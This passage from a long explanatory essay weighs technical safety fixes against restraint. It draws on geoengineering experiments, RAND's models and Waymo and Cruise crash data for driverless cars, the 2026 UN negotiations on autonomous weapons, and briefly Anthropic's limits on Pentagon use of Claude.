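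Events in Washington State support the critics better. In March 2020 the legislature passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that let public agencies use face recognition if, among other conditions, suppliers allowed independent tests of whether the software works equally well for different groups. The American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium. The testing requirement may have made it easier for lawmakers to allow the technology, but nobody knows whether a moratorium would have passed without it.

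### What people do when they hear about solar geoengineering

We can't tell from cases like these what would have happened without the fix. Climate researchers have tried to find out with experiments. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, without removing any carbon dioxide. Many scientists feared that merely discussing it would make people less willing to cut emissions. Critics have the same worry about ethical robots.

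Dan Kahan and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), surveyed about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Those who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group. An experiment by Christine Merk and colleagues, *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), is more persuasive because it measured spending rather than stated concern. They gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. People who had learned about spraying particles into the atmosphere bought more offsets than people who had not. Merk and colleagues think this was because the idea alarmed them. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax and found that information about geoengineering did not reduce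 support for the tax.

How a fix is described seems to matter, though. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019), Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues gave Americans different descriptions of geoengineering. Those who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change, which reduced their support for cutting emissions. Describing it as a small part of a larger solution did not have this effect. A company selling robots is more likely to describe its technical fix as a major solution.

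Talbot Andrews and colleagues (2022) found a different danger. They had groups play a game in which one player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering to help prevent a disaster, and the others could contribute money towards preventing it. The others kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers often didn't use it because they expected the others to stop, even though using it would have left everyone better off. Anyone who opposes work on safer robots because it might weaken support for a ban could be making the same mistake.

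These experiments are the best evidence available on crowding out, but they may understate the risk for robots. Spraying particles into the sky sounds drastic, and hearing that scientists are considering it may convince people that the climate is in serious trouble, whereas an ethics program sounds reassuring. Nobody was trying to sell geoengineering to the participants in the German experiment, but a robot's maker usually supplies both the robot and the claim that it is ethical. The experiments also recorded what individuals did shortly after reading a text, so the results would not show a government postponing a ban for ten years or a charity gradually moving its grants to engineers.

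### How strong the evidence is, and what would settle it

There is fairly good evidence that companies use fixes to make products look legitimate. FoloToy did so openly, and Axon tried to. The evidence that this reduces support for restraint is much weaker. Raimi and colleagues found that effect, but for a different technology and only when it was described in one way. California's legislators voted almost unanimously for their moratorium even after FoloToy's bear had improved. California's veto in 2025 and Washington's law in 2020 are both consistent with fixes delaying restraint, but lawmakers may simply have disliked the stricter proposals. None of these cases provides evidence that money moved from restraint to fixes, and nobody involved was tracking whether it did.

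The cases are also biased in favour of restraint. People remember the Taser drone because its critics won. Where technical fixes crowd out restraint completely, nobody resigns and no senator introduces a bill, leaving researchers little to find. Outsiders also tested the toys and the face recognition software and published the results, which gave campaigners evidence they would not have if a company tested its own robot and kept the failures private.

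An experiment could separate the effect of a safer robot from the effect of calling it ethical. Researchers would describe the linen robot to five groups of people, chosen at random:

- The first hears only how often it injures residents.
- The second hears that an ethics program has halved the injuries.
- The third hears that a speed limit has halved them.
- The fourth hears that the maker expects an ethics program to halve them in two years.
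- The fifth hears that the robot has an ethics program, which has made no difference to injuries.

Each person would then say whether the home should keep the robot away from residents, and divide a small sum of real money between improving robots and hiring staff. If the second group were more willing than the third to let the robot near residents, the label would be making people more accepting of the robot than its safety record justifies. The fourth group would show whether a promise reassures people, and the fifth whether a useless program does. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in support for restraint from 50 to 45 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group.

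Legislators may not react as the public does, so the most useful study would survey them. New York's lawmakers have proposed a five-year moratorium on AI toys, and other states may follow. If ten states took up similar bills, researchers could send all their legislators PIRG's test results, and tell a random half of them that Kumma had improved after its failure. They would then ask all the legislators whether they supported a moratorium. After the survey, but well before any vote, they would tell the other half about the improvement. Ten typical states have around 1,500 legislators. If most of them answered, the researchers could detect a fall in support of seven or eight percentage points, which is enough to decide a close vote.

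## What does waiting cost? Evidence from driverless cars

California's moratorium will deprive children of talking toys for four years, and it is unlikely to get anyone hurt. Keeping driverless cars off the road for four years might lead to more deaths, because people would go on driving themselves, and more than 36,000 Americans died in crashes in 2025. Delaying a robot that is safer than the person it replaces can get people killed. Driverless cars are the best robots for testing this objection to restraint, because there is a large public record of how often they hurt people.

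### RAND's comparison of early and late release

*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research institute RAND, suggests that releasing driverless cars that are slightly less safe than human drivers might save lives overall. The cars would crash more at first, but developers could learn from the experience and improve them faster.

In 2017 RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tested a more modest version of this idea in their report *The Enemy of Good*. They compared a policy that allows driverless cars to be sold once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their model estimates road deaths from how quickly people switch to the new cars, how quickly those cars improve, whether people travel more, and whether ordinary cars become safer. They ran it for 500 possible futures.

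RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 per cent of the miles Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which don't go on sale until 2040. People trust these cars more and take only 30 years to reach that share, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

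The results are mostly the same in the other futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report's finding that early release saves more lives in the short term "in nearly all conditions". In the long term, waiting saved at best about as many lives as early release.

A rough calculation suggests that early release saves most of these lives by putting a lot of very safe cars on the road sooner, rather than through the imperfect cars themselves. Suppose that American road deaths would otherwise stay at 37,000 a year, and that the new cars' share of travel rises in a straight line. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because Americans travel more in RAND's first future, but the ratio between them is almost the same. Only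 about 50,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving.

If the early cars stayed just 10 per cent safer, they would save only about 90,000 lives in the same calculation, and waiting would be a much better policy. So the result depends mainly on the assumption that cars improve a great deal soon after their release, and that they improve because they are on the road. If developers could make them just as good by 2035 with simulators and supervised test drives, the number of lives lost by waiting would fall, but only by about a third, because people take decades to replace their cars.

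Kalra did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they drove slightly better than people, because she thought a bad crash might cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry. She thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between". RAND discloses that her husband had worked on Google's driverless cars and co-founded a company that was developing its own, though it says neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

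Neither scenario has happened. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year, then added San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its driverless cars stayed off freeways until at least the end of 2024. This restraint still allowed the cars to learn, which a ban on all but perfect cars would have prevented in RAND's model.

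### How many miles would prove a car safe enough?

People who want the maker to prove that a robot is safe need to say what would count as proof. For deaths, the simplest test is to drive a long way without killing anybody. Suppose driverless cars cause *r* deaths per mile, and that deaths happen independently of one another. The chance of driving *m* miles without a death is then

e^(−*rm*)

The test should be long enough that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives

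*m* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives about 272 million miles without a death. In 2016, when the rate was 1.09, RAND researchers calculated that the cars would need 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The test gets longer as human drivers become safer. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate lasted all year, the cars would need about 303 million miles.

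A car twice as safe as a human driver could easily fail the test, because it would have a 78 per cent chance of being in at least one fatal crash over 272 million miles. After one death, the cars would need to drive about 430 million miles in total to show the same thing. Passing shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Showing that they are slightly better would take far more driving, which is why Kalra and Paddock say in *Driving to Safety* that developers may need hundreds of billions of miles. They called it impossible for the small test fleets of the time to drive that far before the cars went on sale.

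A regulator that demanded this proof before release would therefore never get it. But the regulator could let a few cars carry passengers in one city, count injuries, which are much more common than deaths, and allow more cars only if the results were good.

Even 272 million miles would leave some doubt about the cars now on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange between safety engineers, Phil Koopman calls RAND's paper dated and says later work has found many limits to such calculations. One obvious limit is that developers keep changing the software. A fleet that drove five million miles a week would take about a year to cover 272 million, and by then it would probably be running different software.

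### Waymo's safety record

The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars, from 2021 to 2024, with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same urban areas. They submitted the paper to a journal in July 2026, so it has not yet been peer reviewed.

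Teoh and colleagues' main difficulty was deciding what to count as a crash. Driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact to the government, while people often don't report even crashes that injure somebody. The researchers therefore read the companies' description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a famous name. That left 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver. The researchers had marked 39 of these only as "maybe", so including them more than doubled Waymo's count.

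| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
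| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Causing a non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |

The overall reduction is too large to be luck, but the study doesn't establish whether Waymo's cars are safer for cyclists or pedestrians. It includes only three crashes with cyclists, which is too few to tell. The injury figure also makes the cars look a little safer than they are, because nearly half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Another seven crashes caused harm of unknown severity. Even if all seven injured somebody, Waymo's injury rate would still be around 70 per cent below that of human drivers.

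Waymo's own figures cover many more miles, 271.3 million without a driver to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had in the same places. On these figures, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, and 7 with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. The largest number of avoided crashes was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. In the rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was usually the car in front.

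The company's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

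How much safer driverless cars look depends on the estimate of human crash rates used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis operate and adds an estimate of injuries that drivers never report. The IIHS figure is an average over the whole urban area and doesn't include unreported injuries. Comparing Waymo's own count for the city, 0.67, with the IIHS figure would be harsh on Waymo, because its count includes any alleged injury, but its rate would still be about half the human one.

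The IIHS also relies on Waymo for the number of miles, since no national rule requires companies to report them. Its study does not measure how the cars would do in new places or how other companies' cars perform. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Neither study covers freeways, and Waymo says that the human and driverless figures from its present cities include no appreciable driving in snow. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers does not make a car "safe".

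Extra traffic could cancel some of the benefit. Waymo replies that its cars would cause a net increase in crashes only if they increased total driving by more than 80 per cent. But this depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. A Waymo that replaces somebody's own car could drive five times as far and still injure fewer people, whereas one that replaces a train journey may add to the danger however carefully it drives.

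### What nobody has shown about deaths

The IIHS found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars it studied, but that proves very little. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have expected about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

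Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 272 million miles needed at the national death rate. But it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, which it reports only in combination with serious injuries. It has had about 3 crashes causing death or serious injury, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

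That makes it likely that the cars will prevent deaths too, since most things that reduce serious injuries also reduce deaths. The company has also reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. But these simulations only test the software on crashes that human drivers have already had, so they can't show whether driverless cars will sometimes kill people in ways that human drivers don't.

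### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

In one such failure, in San Francisco in October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and then dragged her, which probably injured her further. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise stopped running its cars without drivers.

If the delay argument applied here, the halt should have led to more deaths, or at least more injuries. Nobody outside the company could work out whether it did. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Cruise cars had 38 crashes in 2023 that might have been reported to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo. But Cruise, unlike Waymo, did not publish the mileage needed to turn its crashes into a rate, so its cars may have been safer or more dangerous than human drivers. A company that wants the public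 to count the lives its cars would save should publish the data needed to check that number.

The regulator could not have answered its question with a crash rate, even a good one. A table of crashes counts the dragging as one injury, the same as a sore neck from a bump. A human driver who has just hit a person would usually know not to drive on with her underneath. It made sense to stop the cars until Cruise understood why its software had driven on, since all of them might do the same.

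Teoh and colleagues write that this crash, and one in 2018 when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, reduced public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. Kalra had feared this kind of backlash, but it didn't stop the industry. Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024, the year after Cruise stopped. California had suspended only Cruise, so people in the city could still use Waymo's cars, which had a better record. Moving fast ended up delaying Cruise, and any company that releases its cars before it can deal with a rare emergency may likewise lose the years it hoped to gain.

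### School buses in Austin

The authorities can also restrict a fleet without stopping it. During the 2025–26 school year, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses while children were getting on and off, because the cars had passed buses illegally. Waymo relied on software updates.

When an ordinary car has a dangerous fault, its maker recalls it and waits for each owner to visit a garage, which some never do. A driverless taxi company can send corrected software to its whole fleet, and that update can itself serve as the recall. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists how easily driverless cars can be upgraded among the factors that determine how many lives they save. But a mistake in an update also reaches every car, and the maker is the first to judge whether the correction works.

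The district did not need to show that the updates would fail. A car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be worse in one situation, and crash figures do not include a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone. Keeping the cars away would have protected the children while Waymo showed that each correction worked.

Agreeing to the request would also have led to very few extra injury crashes. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles in Austin than human drivers do, and they had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026. If average human drivers had driven 1 per cent of those miles instead, there would have been about 0.6 more injury crashes over the whole period. Even that is probably too high, since Waymo could have rerouted many of its cars. In a separate case, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor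 injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Crashes like that are a good reason to be most careful where there are children, but not to give up the benefits everywhere else.

### Why the argument does not carry over to weapons

Ronald Arkin's case for armed robots resembles RAND's case for driverless cars. If robots would spare civilians whom soldiers kill, then more civilians die every year that armies go without them. But RAND's argument depends on several things that are not true of most weapons.

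Developers, passengers and regulators all want cars to hurt fewer people, so they can agree on when a car has improved. But a better weapon is usually one that is better at killing the people its owner wants to kill. It may also kill fewer bystanders, but the owner has to decide how much that matters compared with winning, and the enemy will not share the owner's idea of progress.

Driverless cars would reduce a danger that already exists, because people will go on driving whether or not Waymo sends out more taxis. With autonomous weapons, an army that can attack without risking its soldiers may attack more often. If so, the alternative to an autonomous weapon is sometimes no attack, much as the alternative to a Waymo is sometimes the train. An enemy may also respond by building its own autonomous weapons, whereas driverless taxis don't give anyone a reason to build more dangerous ones.

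RAND's result also depends on machines improving quickly through use. Waymo's cars meet similar intersections millions of times, and the company has to report its crashes to a regulator that publishes them. An army fights far fewer battles, against people who change their behaviour to deceive its machines, and it has reasons to keep its mistakes secret. While the weapons were still improving, the people they killed by mistake would mostly be foreigners who had no say in their deployment and would gain nothing from the next version. Officials could take Cruise's cars off the road within weeks of one bad accident, but no regulator has that power over a foreign army's weapons.

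For some weapons, the argument for speed is stronger. A gun that shoots down drones protects people from an attack that has already begun, and its maker can test it on thousands of drones without endangering anyone. If a town is under attack every night, waiting a year for a slightly better gun could lead to more deaths than the current gun's mistakes would.

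## Can states agree to hold back? The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Since November 2012, governments have argued over whether to ban autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch urged in *Losing Humanity*, or to allow them if they pass certain tests and leave people enough judgement over the use of force, as the Pentagon's directive proposed. They still have no treaty, but in November 2026 they agreed to spend two years writing a text that might become one.

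### A ban and a set of tests

To illustrate its fear, Human Rights Watch described a mother who sees her two children playing with toy guns near a soldier and runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier would probably understand that she is frightened. A robot might detect only two armed figures and a third person running towards it.

Under the Pentagon's directive, senior officials had to approve most new autonomous weapons before development began, and again before soldiers could use them. They had to check that the weapon worked in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. If the weapon could not finish an attack in the time its commander intended, it had to break off or request instructions from an operator. The directive exempted guns that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision, but only if those guns did not select people as targets. So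 the Pentagon also thought weapons that target people need more scrutiny than those that only target missiles.

These tests would catch many faults, but they might not protect the mother. A weapon can do what its commander intended in every trial and still shoot her if no trial included someone like her. A ban would protect her from the robot, but a soldier who panics could still shoot her.

The directive also binds only one government, which can change it at any time. The deputy defence secretary could waive the approvals when the military need was urgent. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post, President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026 that the department had not released by late September.

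### Governments take up the case for humane weapons

Ronald Arkin's hope that robots might spare civilians soon became an argument that governments used against a ban. In March 2018 the United States submitted a working paper to the UN's group of experts under the title *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It listed five kinds of benefit:

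- Munitions can destroy or disable themselves, so that they don't kill somebody years later.
- Software can make commanders more aware of where civilians are.
- Computers can produce better estimates of what an attack will do.
- Weapons that identify, track and engage targets automatically can strike more accurately.
- Machines can give soldiers under attack more time, so that they need not fire back at once.

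The American delegation concluded that governments should encourage this kind of innovation instead of stigmatising or banning it.

Only the fourth benefit depends on a weapon choosing its own target, and even there a person could choose the target and leave the missile to follow it. A shell that destroys itself after missing doesn't select a target, and software that finds civilians in video footage can inform an officer's decision. Most of the list therefore shows that computers can make weapons safer for civilians, which campaigners could accept while still wanting a ban. The United States didn't compare civilian deaths with and without autonomous targeting, which it would have needed to do to support the rest.

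Other governments have made similar arguments. In an unofficial machine transcript of a September 2026 meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a Russian diplomat says his government already sees big advantages in these weapons for reducing harm and has heard no convincing case for new restrictions. India's ambassador warned against stigmatising new technology. The UN Secretary-General's summary of states' views, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), covers potential benefits as well as concerns.

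A government could believe all this and still support a treaty, because the humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons counts against a total ban but gives no reason to reject every limit. The Red Cross proposal, for example, would let armies use autonomous guns against incoming missiles, where the argument is strongest.

### Competition and the problem of checking software

Suppose two hostile neighbours each own thousands of drones that cannot attack until a pilot approves the target. Both would be safer if neither let its drones attack without approval. But each fears that the other will remove this limit when a war starts, and that its own drones will then be too slow, or useless once the enemy jams the pilots' radio link. If either government is sure that the other will cheat, it will want to prepare to cheat first.

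Arms control treaties usually deal with this fear by making cheating slow and visible. A country that wants a secret stock of chemical weapons has to make and store the chemicals, and inspectors may find the plant. But the drones are already legal and in service, so a country that cheats only has to hide a change in the software. Wallach warned that an owner could reverse that change before each inspection.

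Attacks also leave poor evidence. The wreckage may show what kind of drone hit a lorry, but not whether somebody approved the strike. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the campaign group ICRAC, suggested a partial remedy in 2013. Roughly, it works like this:

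1. For each attack, the army records what the operator saw and the command the operator gave.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code, called a hash, which would come out differently if anyone altered the record.
3. The army deposits the code with an international body and keeps the record secret.
4. If another government later claims that a machine acted alone, the army shows inspectors the record of that attack, and they check that it still produces the same code.

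This would let an army prove its innocence without revealing every operation. But it would not show that the operator had thought about the target, since someone who approved a hundred strikes in an hour would leave a hundred valid records. An army could also carry out a secret attack without depositing a code, which would look suspicious only if inspectors could work out whose drone it was. The method would make cheating riskier without ruling it out, and it requires governments to agree to keep the records.

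Limits on training and sales would be easier to check than a ban on a hidden setting, because an army cannot easily hide how it trains thousands of soldiers or what its manufacturers advertise to foreign buyers. But a ban on selling weapons that hunt people would do less to reassure the two neighbours, who each worry about what the other will do on the first night of a war.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

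Campaigners often point out that governments have banned a weapon before armies adopted it. In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyesight, and a Chinese company was advertising one. The ban has no inspectors, yet no army has openly adopted a blinding laser since.

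But armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to stop enemy soldiers. They also kept the lasers they valued most, since the ban does not cover lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they blind someone by accident. And doctors can recognise injuries from a blinding laser, whereas an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one. The case shows that a ban can hold without inspections, but it is weaker evidence that one would hold for a weapon that armies badly want.

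Landmines are a closer match, because armies did value them. In 1996 the convention's members agreed only on tighter restrictions, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the convention. They signed it in Ottawa 14 months later, in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined, but the countries that did have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. Since an anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon that targets people, the treaty's members have already accepted one version of the rule the Red Cross now wants.

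In 2021, the convention's review conference failed to agree on new law for autonomous weapons. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, saw the same conditions that had led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Since then, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A Reuters report from March 2026, carried by ThePrint, lists these departures among the difficulties facing the talks in Geneva.

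Those five countries left because Russia, a neighbour that had never joined, seemed likely to attack them. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put them under the same pressure, and probably more, because a drone that can keep fighting when its radio is jammed may matter more in the next war than a landmine.

### A rule that lets one country stop the rest

The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. It can also slow the work through procedure. In November 2023 Russia objected to the presence of observers, and the members had to hold the whole meeting informally and negotiate its final document behind closed doors, according to *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The group also reports that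 the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes because the members had agreed on a shortened format.

At the convention's 2023 meeting, the members gave a group of government experts three years to write "elements of an instrument", without saying what kind of instrument. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the members had committed themselves to low ambitions until 2026, the year by which the Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross wanted a finished treaty.

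However, there is a reasonable case for consensus. Japan, South Korea and India argue for keeping the talks in a body that includes the major military powers. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned in September 2026 against moving the talks elsewhere. A ban signed only by states without autonomous weapons would not have stopped either of the two neighbours. But if the powers that build the weapons can veto every draft, any text they accept is likely to leave them free to do what they already planned.

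### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts held 30 days of formal meetings over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. By December 2025 they had a provisional definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, after years of earlier talks had failed to produce one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening.

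The draft of July 2026 went well beyond a definition. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The draft would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It called for human judgement and control, with specific measures to put them into practice, and for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The weapons would also have had to be adequately predictable and reliable, and their operation traceable and explainable.

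The Red Cross regretted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people. It also wanted the experts to restore an earlier provision that would have limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard. But if a weapon has stored the bus as a target and strikes after it has gone back to carrying civilians, it kills civilians without any malfunction. A tank is much less likely than a bus to be put to civilian use.

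The final session ran from 31 August until the early hours of 5 September. IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after officials had switched off the UN cameras and asked campaigners to leave. The two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", as well as a provision on ethical considerations. They also removed a requirement for people to review military targets that AI had identified, although *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, published by Fakti, says the requirement covered only certain targets. Both outlets drew on The Washington Post, which relied on documents and on three people who knew about the closed talks.

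Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further cuts. The final text no longer mentions the weapons' design and development, traceability or explainability, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. The last change matters if police forces acquire these weapons, because human rights law allows police to kill only as a last resort, while humanitarian law lets soldiers attack enemy fighters on sight.

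The text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and still restricts weapons that cannot comply. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result". Austria's representative told the same meeting that the text was well below her country's expectations, but she wanted negotiations to start from it. Türkiye set the condition that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of the experts' last session.

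The cuts are hard to reconcile with the humanitarian argument. If autonomous weapons are to protect civilians better than soldiers do, they must be reliable, so a government that believes in them should be glad to promise it. A strict predictability requirement could outlaw every autonomous weapon, since the user never knows exactly what the weapon will hit, but the July draft called only for adequate predictability. The Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to function as people anticipate.

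It seems, then, that American diplomats refused to accept an international standard much like one their own military already applies. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, suggests they did so because the United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and because Washington wanted flexibility over human judgement. If so, the two sides are closer on what makes a weapon acceptable than on whether other countries may hold them to that standard.

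### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross reports that 163 states voted in favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that five states voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

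That was only slightly more support than in 2025, when Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour. But the request was stronger, since in 2025 the United Nations General Assembly had asked the convention's members only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The United States and Israel have also joined the opponents since December 2024, when only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against that year's resolution, according to Fakti.

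A vote in the General Assembly commits a government to very little, so other counts give a better idea of how many would negotiate. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate, including 70 members of the convention, or 55 per cent of its membership. By halfway through the November conference, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

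The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations but did not get them. After talking all night, the delegates agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

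Under the new mandate, as Anews describes it, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which may be a binding protocol. They still have to work by consensus.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The substitute, "elaborate", does not rule out a treaty, because the General Assembly used it when it set up the talks that produced the UN's cybercrime treaty. The subject of the mandate may be a bigger obstacle. Experts who have to explain how existing law applies may only repeat that law, which allows a robot to kill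 an enemy soldier if it does so accurately. Peter Asaro's objection to letting a machine make the decision to kill at all would then have no obvious place in the text.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed on immediate negotiations, saying in a statement quoted by Anews that "while an opportunity has been missed, the imperative to act remains." Both descriptions are accurate, because governments have moved from discussing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but the agreement does not require anyone to give up a weapon, now or in 2028.

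Reports differ on who did most to block a stronger result. An NPR story carried by WAMC says advocacy groups complained of obstruction largely by Russia, although activists also accused the United States. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the same three countries and says Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings.

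Russia seems to have used procedure more openly, but the United States worked just as hard on the wording in September. Outsiders can't divide the blame more precisely because many of the discussions were closed to observers. The division matters less under a consensus rule, since the United States could have blocked the mandate alone even if Russia had dropped its objections.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

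While diplomats debated limits on states, a company tried to set its own. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

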